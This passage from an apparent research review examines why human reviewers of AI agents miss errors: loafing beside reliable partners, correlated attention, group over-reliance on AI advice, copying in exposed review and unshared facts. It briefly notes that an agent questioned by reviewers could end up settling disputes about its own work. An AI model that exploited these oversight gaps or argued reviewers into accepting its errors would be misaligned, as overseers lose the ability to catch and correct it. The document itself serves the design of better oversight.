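People may also check less when their reliable partner is a machine. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches and other defects. Some worked alone, and the rest double-checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects, and the five it missed were all in the last quarter of the session. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

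Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If the same happens with AI agents, a log showing that a reviewer opened every part of the trace would not prove that they were thinking about it.

Loafing may not explain this, however. The people working alone found defects throughout the session, whereas those who followed the robot went through three-quarters of it without finding anything new. Rare targets are harder to find even when people work alone, so rarity could account for some or all of the difference.

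The robot and the person together still found about 94 of the 96 defects, missing 1.7 on average. If the person had searched as well as those who worked alone, the pair would have missed 0.8. That difference lowers the combined detection rate only from 99% to 98%, so a company that looked only at that rate would hardly notice that twice as many defects were reaching its customers.

### Two people watching the same display

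A pair can also lose much of its advantage over one person even when neither slacks. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a realistic simulator. One pilot in each crew flew while the other monitored, and they swapped roles between flights. The table shows the average time pilots spent looking at the attitude display (which shows whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or banking) and the main navigation display.

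| Display and pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, flying pilot | 213 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Attitude, monitoring pilot | 59 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Navigation, flying pilot | 18 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Navigation, monitoring pilot | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |

Once the autopilot was on, the flying pilot looked much less at the attitude display. The monitoring pilot could have compensated by looking at it more, but also looked at it less. The two pilots then divided their attention between the displays in almost the same way. Jarvis concludes that both pilots in a crew can have the same weaknesses in monitoring, and that this may cause some of the accidents blamed on poor monitoring.

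In the two-reviewer formula, such a pair could have a high error correlation even if both pilots work hard. The study does not show how high, because it measured where the pilots looked, not which problems they missed. Similar totals also do not prove that the pilots looked at the same display at the same moment. But their separate roles were not enough to make them watch different things.

### Why people hold back

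One explanation, which Cymek and colleagues take from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. When one diligent person could do all the checking, a second person's effort may seem pointless.

The refund example from the section on lone reviewers shows how strong this incentive can be. One person's careful checking raised the chance of a correct refund by 6 percentage points, and a bonus of €16.67 made it worthwhile. If an independent colleague is already checking carefully, the second reviewer adds only 2.4 points, so the bonus has to be €41.67. The shop would have to offer this bonus to both reviewers to keep them both checking carefully.

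This also explains why a reliable partner encourages loafing. If the colleague caught 90% of the errors, the second reviewer would add only 0.6 points and would need a bonus of about €167. A reviewer who believes that the colleague isn't checking has more reason to check, because no one else would catch the errors.

The problem is worse when an employer sees only the team's result, because a person who skips a check gets the same credit as the one who made it, and the two can share the blame for a miss. Participants in the chemical-plant experiment felt less responsible in pairs. When asked on a four-point scale whether they were solely responsible for the monitoring, people working alone gave a median answer of 4 and members of pairs 1.5. But the two groups reported similar motivation and a similar sense of liability, so the evidence that people loaf because they expect less blame is weak.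 Asking reviewers whether they are still motivated also may not reveal that they have started to check less.

People can also pass responsibility to the machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission and commission errors. A reviewer overseeing an AI agent that reports on its own work could end up relying on both a colleague and the agent.

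Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of pairs and individuals with people overseeing an AI agent, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to that work. Cymek notes that earlier research found less loafing on difficult tasks, where people expect their partner to miss things. Reading a long trace is difficult, so reviewers may loaf less on it than participants did on the two-click checks in the chemical plant. Approving a routine payment is more like those checks, so the results seem more likely to apply there.

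### What restores the effort

Of the remedies for reduced checking, individual feedback has the best evidence. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that people who shared the task but expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and that these pairs outperformed individuals. The participants received no feedback while they worked, so expecting to be evaluated must have been enough. The effect might fade if the feedback never came or had no consequences.

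The shop can give such feedback only if it knows what each reviewer caught. Recording each reviewer's verdict before they see the others' would show who flagged which step. Planting errors would also show what each reviewer missed. Counting pages opened or minutes spent would be easier, but the people who searched circuit boards after the robot would have looked diligent by both measures.

The evidence for accountability in general is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this did not significantly affect their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. An announcement from management may not make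 people feel accountable.

The most recent evidence comes from *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), which reports six experiments with a total of 1,370 participants. In one, people imagined working for a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four AI-written social media posts, two of which contradicted the client's instructions. Some were told that they had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager for review. Others were told that they only had to do a basic check and that no manager would review the posts.

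People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the wrong posts. Le and Kunz conclude that lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency. However, their analysis used how accountable people felt, not which instructions they were randomly assigned. As with the pilots' self-reports, careful people may simply feel more accountable. The instructions also combined several changes, including a manager's review, which could make people more careful because someone will judge their work, or less careful because someone else will catch their mistakes.

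In another of the experiments, participants imagined scheduling appointments at a clinic, where an AI assistant had left out a break that a doctor had asked for. More complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI's output in the version where their work was closely tied to a team's, but there was no such link in the version where they worked independently. This fits with social loafing, but participants had no actual teammates. The stakes also differed, because an error could disrupt the whole team in the first version and had little impact in the second.

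Le and Kunz also compared holding people accountable for following the correct procedure with holding them accountable for the result, using a warranty claim that an AI system had misjudged. Complacent people were more likely to accept the AI's error when the company would judge them on procedure, but not when it would judge them on the result. Le and Kunz therefore favour accountability for results. With a reliable agent, though, it is hard to tell from the results who checked, so it would again be better to judge reviewers on whether they catch planted errors.

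Assigned roles could help by clarifying who must make each check, but the studies of crews give little reason to rely on them alone. The co-pilots in Skitka's study had a defined role and produced no measurable benefit, and the monitoring pilots in the eye-tracking study looked at much the same displays as the flying pilots. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found in a routine error-checking task that a backup system can either strengthen or obscure a person's accountability, depending on the backup system's status. An organization that calls someone the "second reviewer" should therefore also specify which checks that person must make and record whether they made them.

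Keeping the two checks separate has more support. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. The study compared two kinds of pair, so it does not show how much either would improve on one person checking alone.

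This separation can be hard to maintain in hospitals. The 2026 review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an observational study in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's check, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. For the refund agent, the second employee would read the customer's message and the order before seeing the agent's summary or the first employee's approval.

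## Individuals compared with groups that discuss an AI's recommendation

No published experiment appears to compare individuals with teams in overseeing a multi-step AI agent. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge a single AI recommendation. In the most direct comparison, groups that discussed the recommendation were no more accurate than individuals and accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

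### Predicting reoffending alone or in a chatroom

For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida, with eight details such as age, race and earlier crimes, and predicted whether each person would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used for this purpose. The researchers registered their plan in advance and paid a $0.40 bonus for each correct decision.

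Participants first practised alone on eight cases and learned the true outcome after each one. COMPAS was right in five of the eight. Participants then judged six new cases without feedback, either alone or in a chatroom group that had to agree on one prediction. The groups started with three people, but many lost a member, so the comparison covers 93 individuals, 49 groups of three and 43 pairs.

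| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55% | 58% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Average confidence when rejecting a wrong prediction (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), but the differences in how often people followed COMPAS are statistically significant, both when it was right and when it was wrong. COMPAS alone would have been right about 57% of the time.

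Individuals rejected 47% of the AI's wrong predictions and 37% of its right ones. Groups rejected 32% and 24%. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.25 for both individuals and groups, which is very low. Groups were about as bad as individuals at telling wrong predictions from right ones, and they rejected predictions less often.

Groups' lower rate of objection made little difference to their overall accuracy because COMPAS was wrong in more than 40% of cases. With a more reliable AI, the same behaviour would make groups much more accurate than individuals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and individuals and groups reject wrong and correct recommendations at the same rates as before. Individuals would catch nine errors and reject 363 correct recommendations, while groups would catch six and reject 235. Groups would be right 75% of the time and individuals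 63%, even though groups caught fewer errors. However, people would probably reject fewer recommendations from an AI that was almost always right.

The experiment compared groups with the average individual, but did not test the same number of people judging separately. If three people with the individual rates in the table voted without discussion and made independent errors, their majority would reject 46% of the wrong predictions and 31% of the right ones. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.39, which is higher than the groups achieved through discussion. Real voters would make some of the same errors, so they would gain less from voting.

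The assignment to conditions was not perfectly random. Of the 93 individuals, 22 had waited for a group that never formed and then worked alone. The researchers also removed inactive people from the groups, so the remaining members may have been more engaged. The two conditions did not differ significantly in the practice cases, so these problems probably don't explain the whole difference in reliance.

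Discussion did have some benefits, including a smaller gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of White ones correctly, compared with 57% and 59% for groups. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants, so the groups cannot simply have copied its predictions.

Group members were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues regard this as desirable, since people should be sure of correct decisions. Groups may have been more confident partly because they overruled COMPAS less often and kept to the cases that seemed clear. Group members and individuals did not differ significantly in confidence when they accepted a wrong prediction, so a manager could not have used the groups' confidence to find their mistakes.

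### How the AI's answer became the group's answer

The chat logs suggest two ways in which discussion could increase reliance on COMPAS. Some groups started from its prediction. One participant opened by saying that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. Others began by saying they agreed with the machine, so the group discussed whether its answer was reasonable before anyone had offered another.

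Groups also used the prediction as a tiebreaker. In one group, a participant thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third suggested, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first participant, who had been unsure all along, went along with the others.

A firm objection could lead a group to overrule the AI. After one participant repeated COMPAS's prediction that a defendant would reoffend, another disagreed because the defendant's only earlier offence dated from their youth. The other two members quickly agreed with the objection. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups overrule the AI when somebody disagrees firmly, and follow it when nobody has a strong opinion.

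When two people use the AI as a tiebreaker, its answer stands unless both reject it, so the effect is the same as the "both" rule for two separate reviewers. That rule lowers both hits and false alarms, as happened in this experiment. Suppose two people have the individual rates above and err independently. If they settled half of their disagreements by following COMPAS and half by tossing a coin, they would reject 35% of wrong predictions and 25% of right ones. The groups in the experiment rejected 32% of wrong predictions and 24% of right ones.

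The match is suggestive, but Chiang and colleagues did not report how often groups used COMPAS to break a tie, and many groups had three members. Some groups never mentioned the prediction. The chatroom itself may also have increased reliance, because it opened with an automated message that repeated COMPAS's prediction, while individuals saw the prediction only beside the profile. Without a condition in which individuals also saw it twice, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from discussion.

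In theory, discussion could make a group's judgment worse when everyone has seen the same recommendation. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* models how people form opinions, discuss them and vote. In the model, discussion usually improves a majority's judgment, partly because people learn about evidence that only some of them had. It does harm in four exceptions, and in all of them the group gives too much weight to evidence that many members share. An AI recommendation shown to everyone is evidence of this kind. If three people lean towards "will reoffend" mainly because COMPAS predicted it, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the prediction, but it may seem to them like three independent opinions. The model is not about AI advice, so this application is an inference.

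### Diverse groups and a devil's advocate

If groups accept an AI's answer too readily, more disagreement might help. Chiang and colleagues explored this by comparing groups of like-minded people with more diverse groups. Before the main experiment, they assessed each person's way of thinking by measuring how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced that person's predictions. They classed a group as highly diverse if even its two most similar members differed in the direction of these influences.

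The 13 highly diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (p = 0.033), but the diverse groups were not detectably more accurate. They were also less even-handed, tending to rate the Black defendant as lower risk when two profiles differed only in race.

Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison because it was exploratory and included so few diverse groups. The lower reliance could also be due to group size rather than diversity. If ways of thinking were spread evenly in all directions, half of all pairs would count as highly diverse, but only one in sixteen groups of three would, so many of the diverse groups may have been pairs.

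A similar pattern appears when AI systems disagree with each other. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave individuals advice from three or five AIs. People changed their answers most readily when all the AIs agreed. Disagreement within the panel made people less likely to follow its majority, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Both studies suggest that dissent can weaken the influence of a group or panel without helping people identify the right answer.

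Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried to give groups more useful dissent. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that a group has to examine it. People in this role often argue unconvincingly for positions they don't hold, and may worry about being unpopular. The researchers gave the role to GPT-3.5, a now-old language model.

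The task was again to predict reoffending, this time with recommendations from a model that the researchers had trained themselves. The researchers left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier crimes out of the training data so that the model would do badly on an unfamiliar kind of case. On the profiles in the main experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants made their own predictions before seeing the model's, then discussed the case and decided by majority vote.

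The 350 participants formed 120 groups. Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It either posed three short challenges at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone agreed with the view it had to oppose.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Result compared with no advocate |
|---|---|---|
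| None | 24 | |
| Opening challenges to the AI | 28 | Followed right recommendations somewhat more (p = 0.062) |
| Opening challenges to the majority | 23 | No significant effect |
| Ongoing challenges to the AI | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Ongoing challenges to the majority | 17 | No significant effect |

The gain in accuracy was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. A single p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence when the study compared four kinds of advocate. More importantly for oversight, none of the advocates significantly changed how often groups followed a wrong recommendation. The accuracy gain came mainly from familiar cases, although groups most needed help with unfamiliar ones. The advocate had access only to the AI's recommendation, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that it might do better if it also had information about how the researchers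 had trained the AI.

Participants did not enjoy the version with an advocate, although it improved accuracy. They rated their own performance lowest in that condition and found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did (3.8 compared with 4.4 out of 5). Their discussions were longer, and the advocate sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that were not in the profile. If the accuracy gain is real, an organisation that chose its review format by participant satisfaction would have dropped the most accurate one.

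### When discussion improves judgment

By contrast, a small study from Milan suggests that teams rely on an AI less than individuals do. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students who worked alone with an AI and to six teams of four. The "AI" was a simulation with scripted answers, 13 right and six wrong. The first nine were all right, to build trust before the errors began. Natali and colleagues also conclude that the AI helped both individuals and teams, but that talking to other people improved performance more than the AI did.

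With only six teams, the result could depend on who happened to be in them. Two differences from the COMPAS experiment could also explain the lower reliance. First, all the students answered each puzzle alone before they saw the AI's answer, and some teams also reached a joint answer before seeing it. Second, one person can show the others that a solution to a logic puzzle is correct, whereas nobody in the COMPAS chatroom could prove that a defendant would reoffend.

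Stronger evidence for discussion comes from a study without AI advice. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. A group can combine the numbers its members already have in mind, or it can build a new estimate from parts. For instance, it might reason that the tower is as tall as a 100-storey building and that each storey is 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres. The researchers call the second method Collective Fermi Estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

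In the first experiment, 125 groups of four discussed questions in a chatroom after each member had answered alone. The groups' agreed estimates had an error about 39% lower than the average of their members' first estimates. The COMPAS experiment lacks this comparison between a discussion and the same people's separate judgments. Some of the improvement may have come from extra time, because the groups had up to five minutes for each question, while each person had five minutes for all eight questions in the first round.

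Groups that broke the problem into parts did better than groups that mostly exchanged numbers, although their members had started out no more accurate. Groups that talked longer were not significantly more accurate. Within each group, members contributed about equally, however good their first estimates were. In the position paper *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, which has no new data, Naiseh, Webb and colleagues worry that groups give everyone's opinion equal weight even when one member knows more. Equal participation did not prevent a better answer, at least in the groups described above.

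The second experiment tested whether the method caused the improvement. The researchers told 30 groups to break each problem into parts and another 30 to share and combine their first estimates. The groups that broke problems into parts made smaller errors (p = 0.039), but the confidence interval for the standardised effect size included zero. The result supports the method but does not show that its advantage is large.

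In the third experiment, all 160 participants had to break problems into parts, half of them in groups of four and half alone. Those who had worked in groups gave more accurate answers afterwards (p < 0.001). In the written discussions, people in groups used more phrases such as "too much" or "too little", which suggests that they corrected one another's assumptions. This may explain their greater accuracy, since people whose discussions contained more of these phrases made smaller errors.

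This experiment comes closest to showing that discussion adds something to a good method. But the planned test treated answers from members of the same group as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It also compared individual answers from people who had talked with those from people who had not, so it does not show that a group of four beats the combined estimates of four people working separately. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), an earlier study from the same line of research, supports combining discussion with independence. It found that a large crowd became more accurate when people deliberated in small groups that had no contact with one another.

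Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that their results concern numerical estimates and may not extend to yes-or-no judgments, explanations or plans. A group might still adapt their method to review an agent's work. In the jacket run described earlier, a group could start from the 20 cartons the agent ordered and ask whether that sounds right, or it could recalculate the order from the number of jackets needed and the number in each carton. Recalculating would expose the mistake only if somebody took the carton size from the supplier's current information. A group that copied it from the agent's notes would get 20 cartons again and be wrongly reassured.

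The experiments conflict less than they first seem to. Discussion helped most when people generated and corrected their own reasoning, and least when everyone saw a ready-made answer from the start. No study has varied only whether people start with such an answer while also comparing groups with individuals, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it holds, it supports the advice of Mitchell and colleagues that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's.

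### What a single recommendation leaves out

Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, and the COMPAS experiment is a good example. Participants saw eight details and one prediction, and could not look anything up. A person reviewing an agent first has to find the step that deserves attention and choose a check that could expose an error. A group might do this better because one member thinks of a check the others overlook. It might also spend its time on whichever step somebody mentions first. Studies of one-shot recommendations cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

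Some differences between predicting reoffending and checking an agent's work favour groups. Reoffending is so hard to predict that people without AI advice were right only 47.5% of the time in a pilot study, but reviewers can often prove that an agent made an error. For example, an employee who opens the customer's second order can show colleagues that the refund should be €80, so they don't need a tiebreaker.

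Other differences could make groups worse. Participants in the COMPAS experiment had seen the program fail in practice, and one of them used those failures as an argument against it. A sceptical reviewer of a reliable agent has few such failures to cite. The cases were also unconnected, so accepting a wrong prediction about one defendant did not affect the next profile. In a run, if a group approves the wrong carton size at step 3, the calculation at step 9 will agree with the size it approved. It would therefore be a mistake to use the hit rates of 47% and 32% in the formula for a 50-step job.

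An agent can also respond to its reviewers. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people in most studies of AI-assisted decisions receive one prediction to accept or reject, sometimes with an explanation. A conversational system can answer objections and restate its position. In some studies this helped people rely on the system more appropriately, and in others it led them to accept its errors. Reviewers who disagree about an agent's step may ask the agent, and its reply would then settle a disagreement about its own work.

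Finally, participants in the experiments did not choose when to talk or what to talk about. A team overseeing an agent would have to choose during the run which steps to discuss, because discussing every step of a 50-step run would take 50 meetings.

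## How limits on communication change what reviewers find

People who oversee the same agent often can't discuss its decisions fully. They may work different shifts, share only an approval screen, or have seconds before a payment goes out. The table lists five levels of contact and what each allows, based only on the information that passes between reviewers. The experiments in this section test parts of the table.

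| Contact | What passes between reviewers | Error it can correct | Error it can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (a rule combines the verdicts) | A miss by one reviewer that the other catches | None |
| Verdicts only | "Stop" or "go on" | A miss, if the colleague flagged the step | A wrong verdict that a colleague copies |
| Verdicts with confidence | How sure each person is | A hesitant wrong verdict | A confident wrong verdict |
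| Short messages | One fact or reason that the sender picks | An error that depends on that fact | A misreading that nobody checks |
| Free discussion | Facts, reasons and questions | A wrong assumption, or an error that shows only when people combine facts | The first opinion anyone voices |

### Seeing a colleague's verdict first

Suppose the online shop shows its second reviewer whether the first one approved a step. Each reviewer catches 60% of errors when working alone, but the second now copies the first verdict half the time and otherwise checks independently. When the first reviewer misses an error, the second misses it 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Both therefore miss 28% of errors, compared with 16% if the second always checked independently.

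An error correlation of 0.5 gave the same 28% earlier because, for two equally good reviewers, copying a share c of verdicts has exactly the same effect as an error correlation of c. Hiding the first verdict stops the copying, but it doesn't help with errors that both reviewers miss because they learned the same checks.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of review arrangements to compare blind and exposed review. In blind review, each agent commits to a judgment before seeing anyone else's, while in exposed review it sees the earlier decision and may copy it. The reviewers are simulated AI agents, and in some arrangements a simulated human arbitrates, so the results follow from the model's assumptions and are not observations of people.

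In one case, an agent proposes an answer, three agents review it, and the majority decides. Each agent's own judgment is correct 90% of the time. On one task in ten, the agents are all correct or all wrong together.

| | Blind review | Exposed review with 80% copying |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority decision | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| All reviewers agree with the proposal | 69% | 91% |
| All reviewers approve, when the proposal is wrong | 10% | 60% |

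A reviewer approves a wrong proposal 82% of the time, either by copying (80%) or by making the same mistake independently (2%). All three reviewers do so 55% of the time, and the tasks on which all agents fail together bring the total to 60%. A manager who tracked only agreement would think that review had improved, although the error rate had nearly tripled. If the shop sent only disputed cases to a human arbiter, the arbiter would never see 60% of the wrong proposals.

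The model can also be used to work out when human judgment is worth its cost. One comparison assumes that humans are right 80% of the time, agents are right 90% of the time, humans cost four times as much as agents, and exposed reviewers copy half the time. If the agents' errors are unrelated, the most accurate arrangement within the budget has one agent propose and six agents review blind. If the agents always make the same errors, the most accurate arrangement has a human propose, one agent review blind, and another human settle any disagreement. Humans help in the second case, despite being less accurate individually, because their mistakes differ from the agents'.

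These results may make exposure look worse than it is. In the model, a reviewer who copies learns nothing from the earlier decision, but a real reviewer might learn where to look from a colleague's mark, as the second inspectors in Cymek's image searches may have done. Blind review also has a cost in the model, and it is no more accurate than exposed review when reviewers don't copy. The shop would therefore most need to know how often people copy when they review an agent's work, which it cannot learn from the model.

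### Pairs looking for a faint signal

Keeping reviewers apart also prevents them from telling each other how sure they are. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, measured how much pairs gain from talking. Two people watched two displays, each showing six striped patches in a circle for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it, then learned the other's choice. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

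The researchers measured sensitivity by how steeply a person's choices shifted towards the right display as the contrast grew. This measure serves the same purpose as d′. The table compares each pair's sensitivity with that of its better member.

| Condition | Pairs | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, similar skill | 15 | Better than the better member (p < 0.001) |
| Verdicts only, no discussion | 14 | No better (p = 0.85) |
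| Discussion, but nobody learns the right answer | 11 | Better (p = 0.022) |
| Discussion, with one member's display made noisy | 11 | No better (p = 0.54) |

When the two people could share only their verdicts, the computer picked one of them at random to settle each disagreement. That person saw both answers and had learned from earlier trials who tended to be right, but the pair's decisions were still no more accurate than those of its better member. The gain from discussion must therefore have come from something people said about the specific case.

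Pairs also gained when nobody told them the right answer. That is encouraging for oversight, because reviewers seldom learn about the silent errors they let through. But each condition had only 11 to 15 pairs, and the pairs that talked and the pairs that exchanged verdicts were in separate experiments.

### What happens when one reviewer is much better

Bahrami and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each person conveys only a level of confidence, meaning the strength of their impression divided by the noise in it. Let s be a person's sensitivity, which is higher when the noise is lower. For a contrast difference of c, that person's confidence averages c × s and varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The pair adds the two confidences. The sum averages c × (s₁ + s₂), and its standard deviation is √2 if the two people's noise is independent. The pair's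 sensitivity is therefore

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

As with averaged suspicion ratings, two equally sensitive people are about 41% more sensitive as a pair than alone. If one is weaker, the pair beats its better member only when the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. Below that threshold, the weaker person's confidence adds more noise than information.

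To show both sides of the line, the table pairs the earlier reviewer, who catches 60% of errors, with each of two colleagues. The false-alarm rate is 10% throughout.

| Colleague's hit rate alone | Colleague's d′ relative to the reviewer's | Pair's hit rate, sharing confidence | Pair's hit rate, also knowing how reliable each person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| 16% | 20% | 51% | 61% |

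With the first colleague, the hit rate rises from 60% to 70%. With the second, it falls to 51%, even though both people report their confidence honestly. The last column uses a rival model, in which people also communicate how noisy their impressions are. The pair can then give the weaker member's impression less weight, and its sensitivity is √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below that of the better member. Bahrami and colleagues rejected this model because pairs with unequal skill did worse than it predicts. In their data, most pairs whose weaker member fell below the 41% threshold did worse than the better member alone.

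*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) found the same loss in a follow-up. The less sensitive member got the noisy display on every trial, so the feedback kept showing who was less reliable. The 15 pairs who talked were still less sensitive than their better member (p = 0.03). Another 15 pairs could not talk and instead showed their confidence by moving a marker up to five steps along a line. They did about as well as their better member and significantly better than the pairs who talked (p = 0.014).

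The researchers suspect that people in conversation treat each other as equally reliable, perhaps out of politeness or because everyone wants to contribute. The experiment did not test those explanations, but it does show that a richer channel can produce worse decisions, and that a pair may listen too much to its weaker member even when they know who that is.

When partners were equally skilled, the ranking reversed. Pairs who only talked had the clearest advantage over their better member. The advantage for pairs who used only the marker fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Pairs who had to do both gained less than those who only talked (p = 0.016), possibly because rating their confidence took attention away from the conversation. Requiring a confidence score from every reviewer could therefore make a good discussion worse.

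A fixed rule of always taking the more confident verdict could replace conversation. *Does interaction matter?* found that this rule worked about as well as interaction for pairs of similar skill but worse for dissimilar pairs. A plausible reason is that a person with poor judgment can still be very confident. In the 2012 study, people who used the marker still made the joint decision themselves, so they could learn to discount a partner who was often confident but wrong.

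Researchers have since used the confidence-sharing formula in other settings, including pairs of adolescents in *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* and pairs linked by touch in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*. Reviewing an agent differs much more from the original task, in which a faint patch vanishes after 85 milliseconds and partners can share only their impressions. A reviewer can reopen the trace and show a colleague the wrong order number. The formula also has the same limits as averaging, because it assumes that noise is independent and that confidence tracks accuracy.

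A study of more realistic images suggests that restricted contact may do harm. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, people searched for a target either alone or in pairs that could exchange only constrained information, without speech or body language. Members of pairs got 33.7% of their first answers wrong, compared with 18.5% and 22.6% in two experiments with isolated people. The paper attributes the difference to communication, but people gave these answers before communicating about the image, so distraction or reduced effort could be responsible. The comparison is also between different experiments.

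Voting looks better in evidence from people judging AI-written arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of an AI model argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Across five experiments, 507 people judged which claim was true. Single judges were right 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. Of the methods for combining several judges' answers, including deliberation, a weighted vote did best, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

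The weighted vote gained about 19 points and single judges gained about 16, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate. The best of several methods is also likely to score lower if the experiment is repeated. The result suggests that a panel may not need a conversation to judge an AI's claims well, but it is weak evidence that a panel beats one careful judge.

### When each reviewer knows something different

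Confidence doesn't help when no reviewer has a reason for doubt. For example, the shop's agent might order jackets in a run of 40 steps, with Ana reading steps 1 to 20 and Ben reading steps 21 to 40. Both read the agent's summary, which lists a good price, the right number of jackets and a reliable supplier. At step 9, Ana sees that the warehouse has emailed to say it will be closed for stocktaking from 12 to 16 October. At step 31, Ben sees the supplier confirm delivery for 14 October.

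Neither fact is alarming alone, so both reviewers approve, and the "either" rule fails because nobody has flagged anything. Sharing confidence makes this worse, since two people who are sure seem more convincing than one. They catch the error only if Ana mentions the closure or Ben mentions the delivery date, and the other person sees the conflict.

Psychologists call a task of this kind a hidden profile. The facts that everybody knows favour one option, but the facts that only single members know show that another is better. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, trace the idea to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985 and describe three habits that lead teams to the wrong option:

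- They compare the preferences they arrived with and look for a majority, instead of pooling facts.
- They mention shared facts more often than unshared ones, and repeat them more often afterwards.
- They put more trust in a fact that somebody else can confirm.

Simple probability accounts for part of the second habit. Say each person mentions any fact they know with a probability of 30%. A fact known to both Ana and Ben comes up 51% of the time, but one known only to Ana comes up 30% of the time. In a team of five, a fact that everyone knows comes up 83% of the time and Ana's fact still only 30%. Adding people who have read nothing but the summary would therefore fill the discussion with the summary. (Ana and Ben have a 51% chance of finding the delivery error, because either fact is enough to expose it.)

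Zercher and colleagues tested teams of students on a hidden profile task about hiring a pilot. Each person had ten minutes to memorise information about the candidates, and the best candidate was apparent only to someone who had all the information. The researchers told participants that each of them knew something the others did not. Even so, the 25 teams of three people were less accurate than 28 teams that could also consult a chatbot with the complete information.

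Another 28 teams had two people and a chatbot that held only the third person's share of the facts. These teams did not outperform the all-human ones. The advantage seems to come from having all the facts in one place, and an AI team member with only some of the facts may be no better than a person at bringing them together. In the shop's case, relying on the agent to pool the facts would bring back the problem of a shared summary. The agent has the whole trace, but it has already handled both dates without detecting the conflict.

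The experiment may exaggerate how much a review team would overlook. The students had to work from memory, while Ana and Ben can search the trace again. Researchers also design hidden profiles so that the shared facts mislead, and it is not known how many agent errors take this form. In the earlier jacket run, the supplier's quote and the shelf booking it contradicted were both in the second half of the trace, so one attentive person could have found that error.

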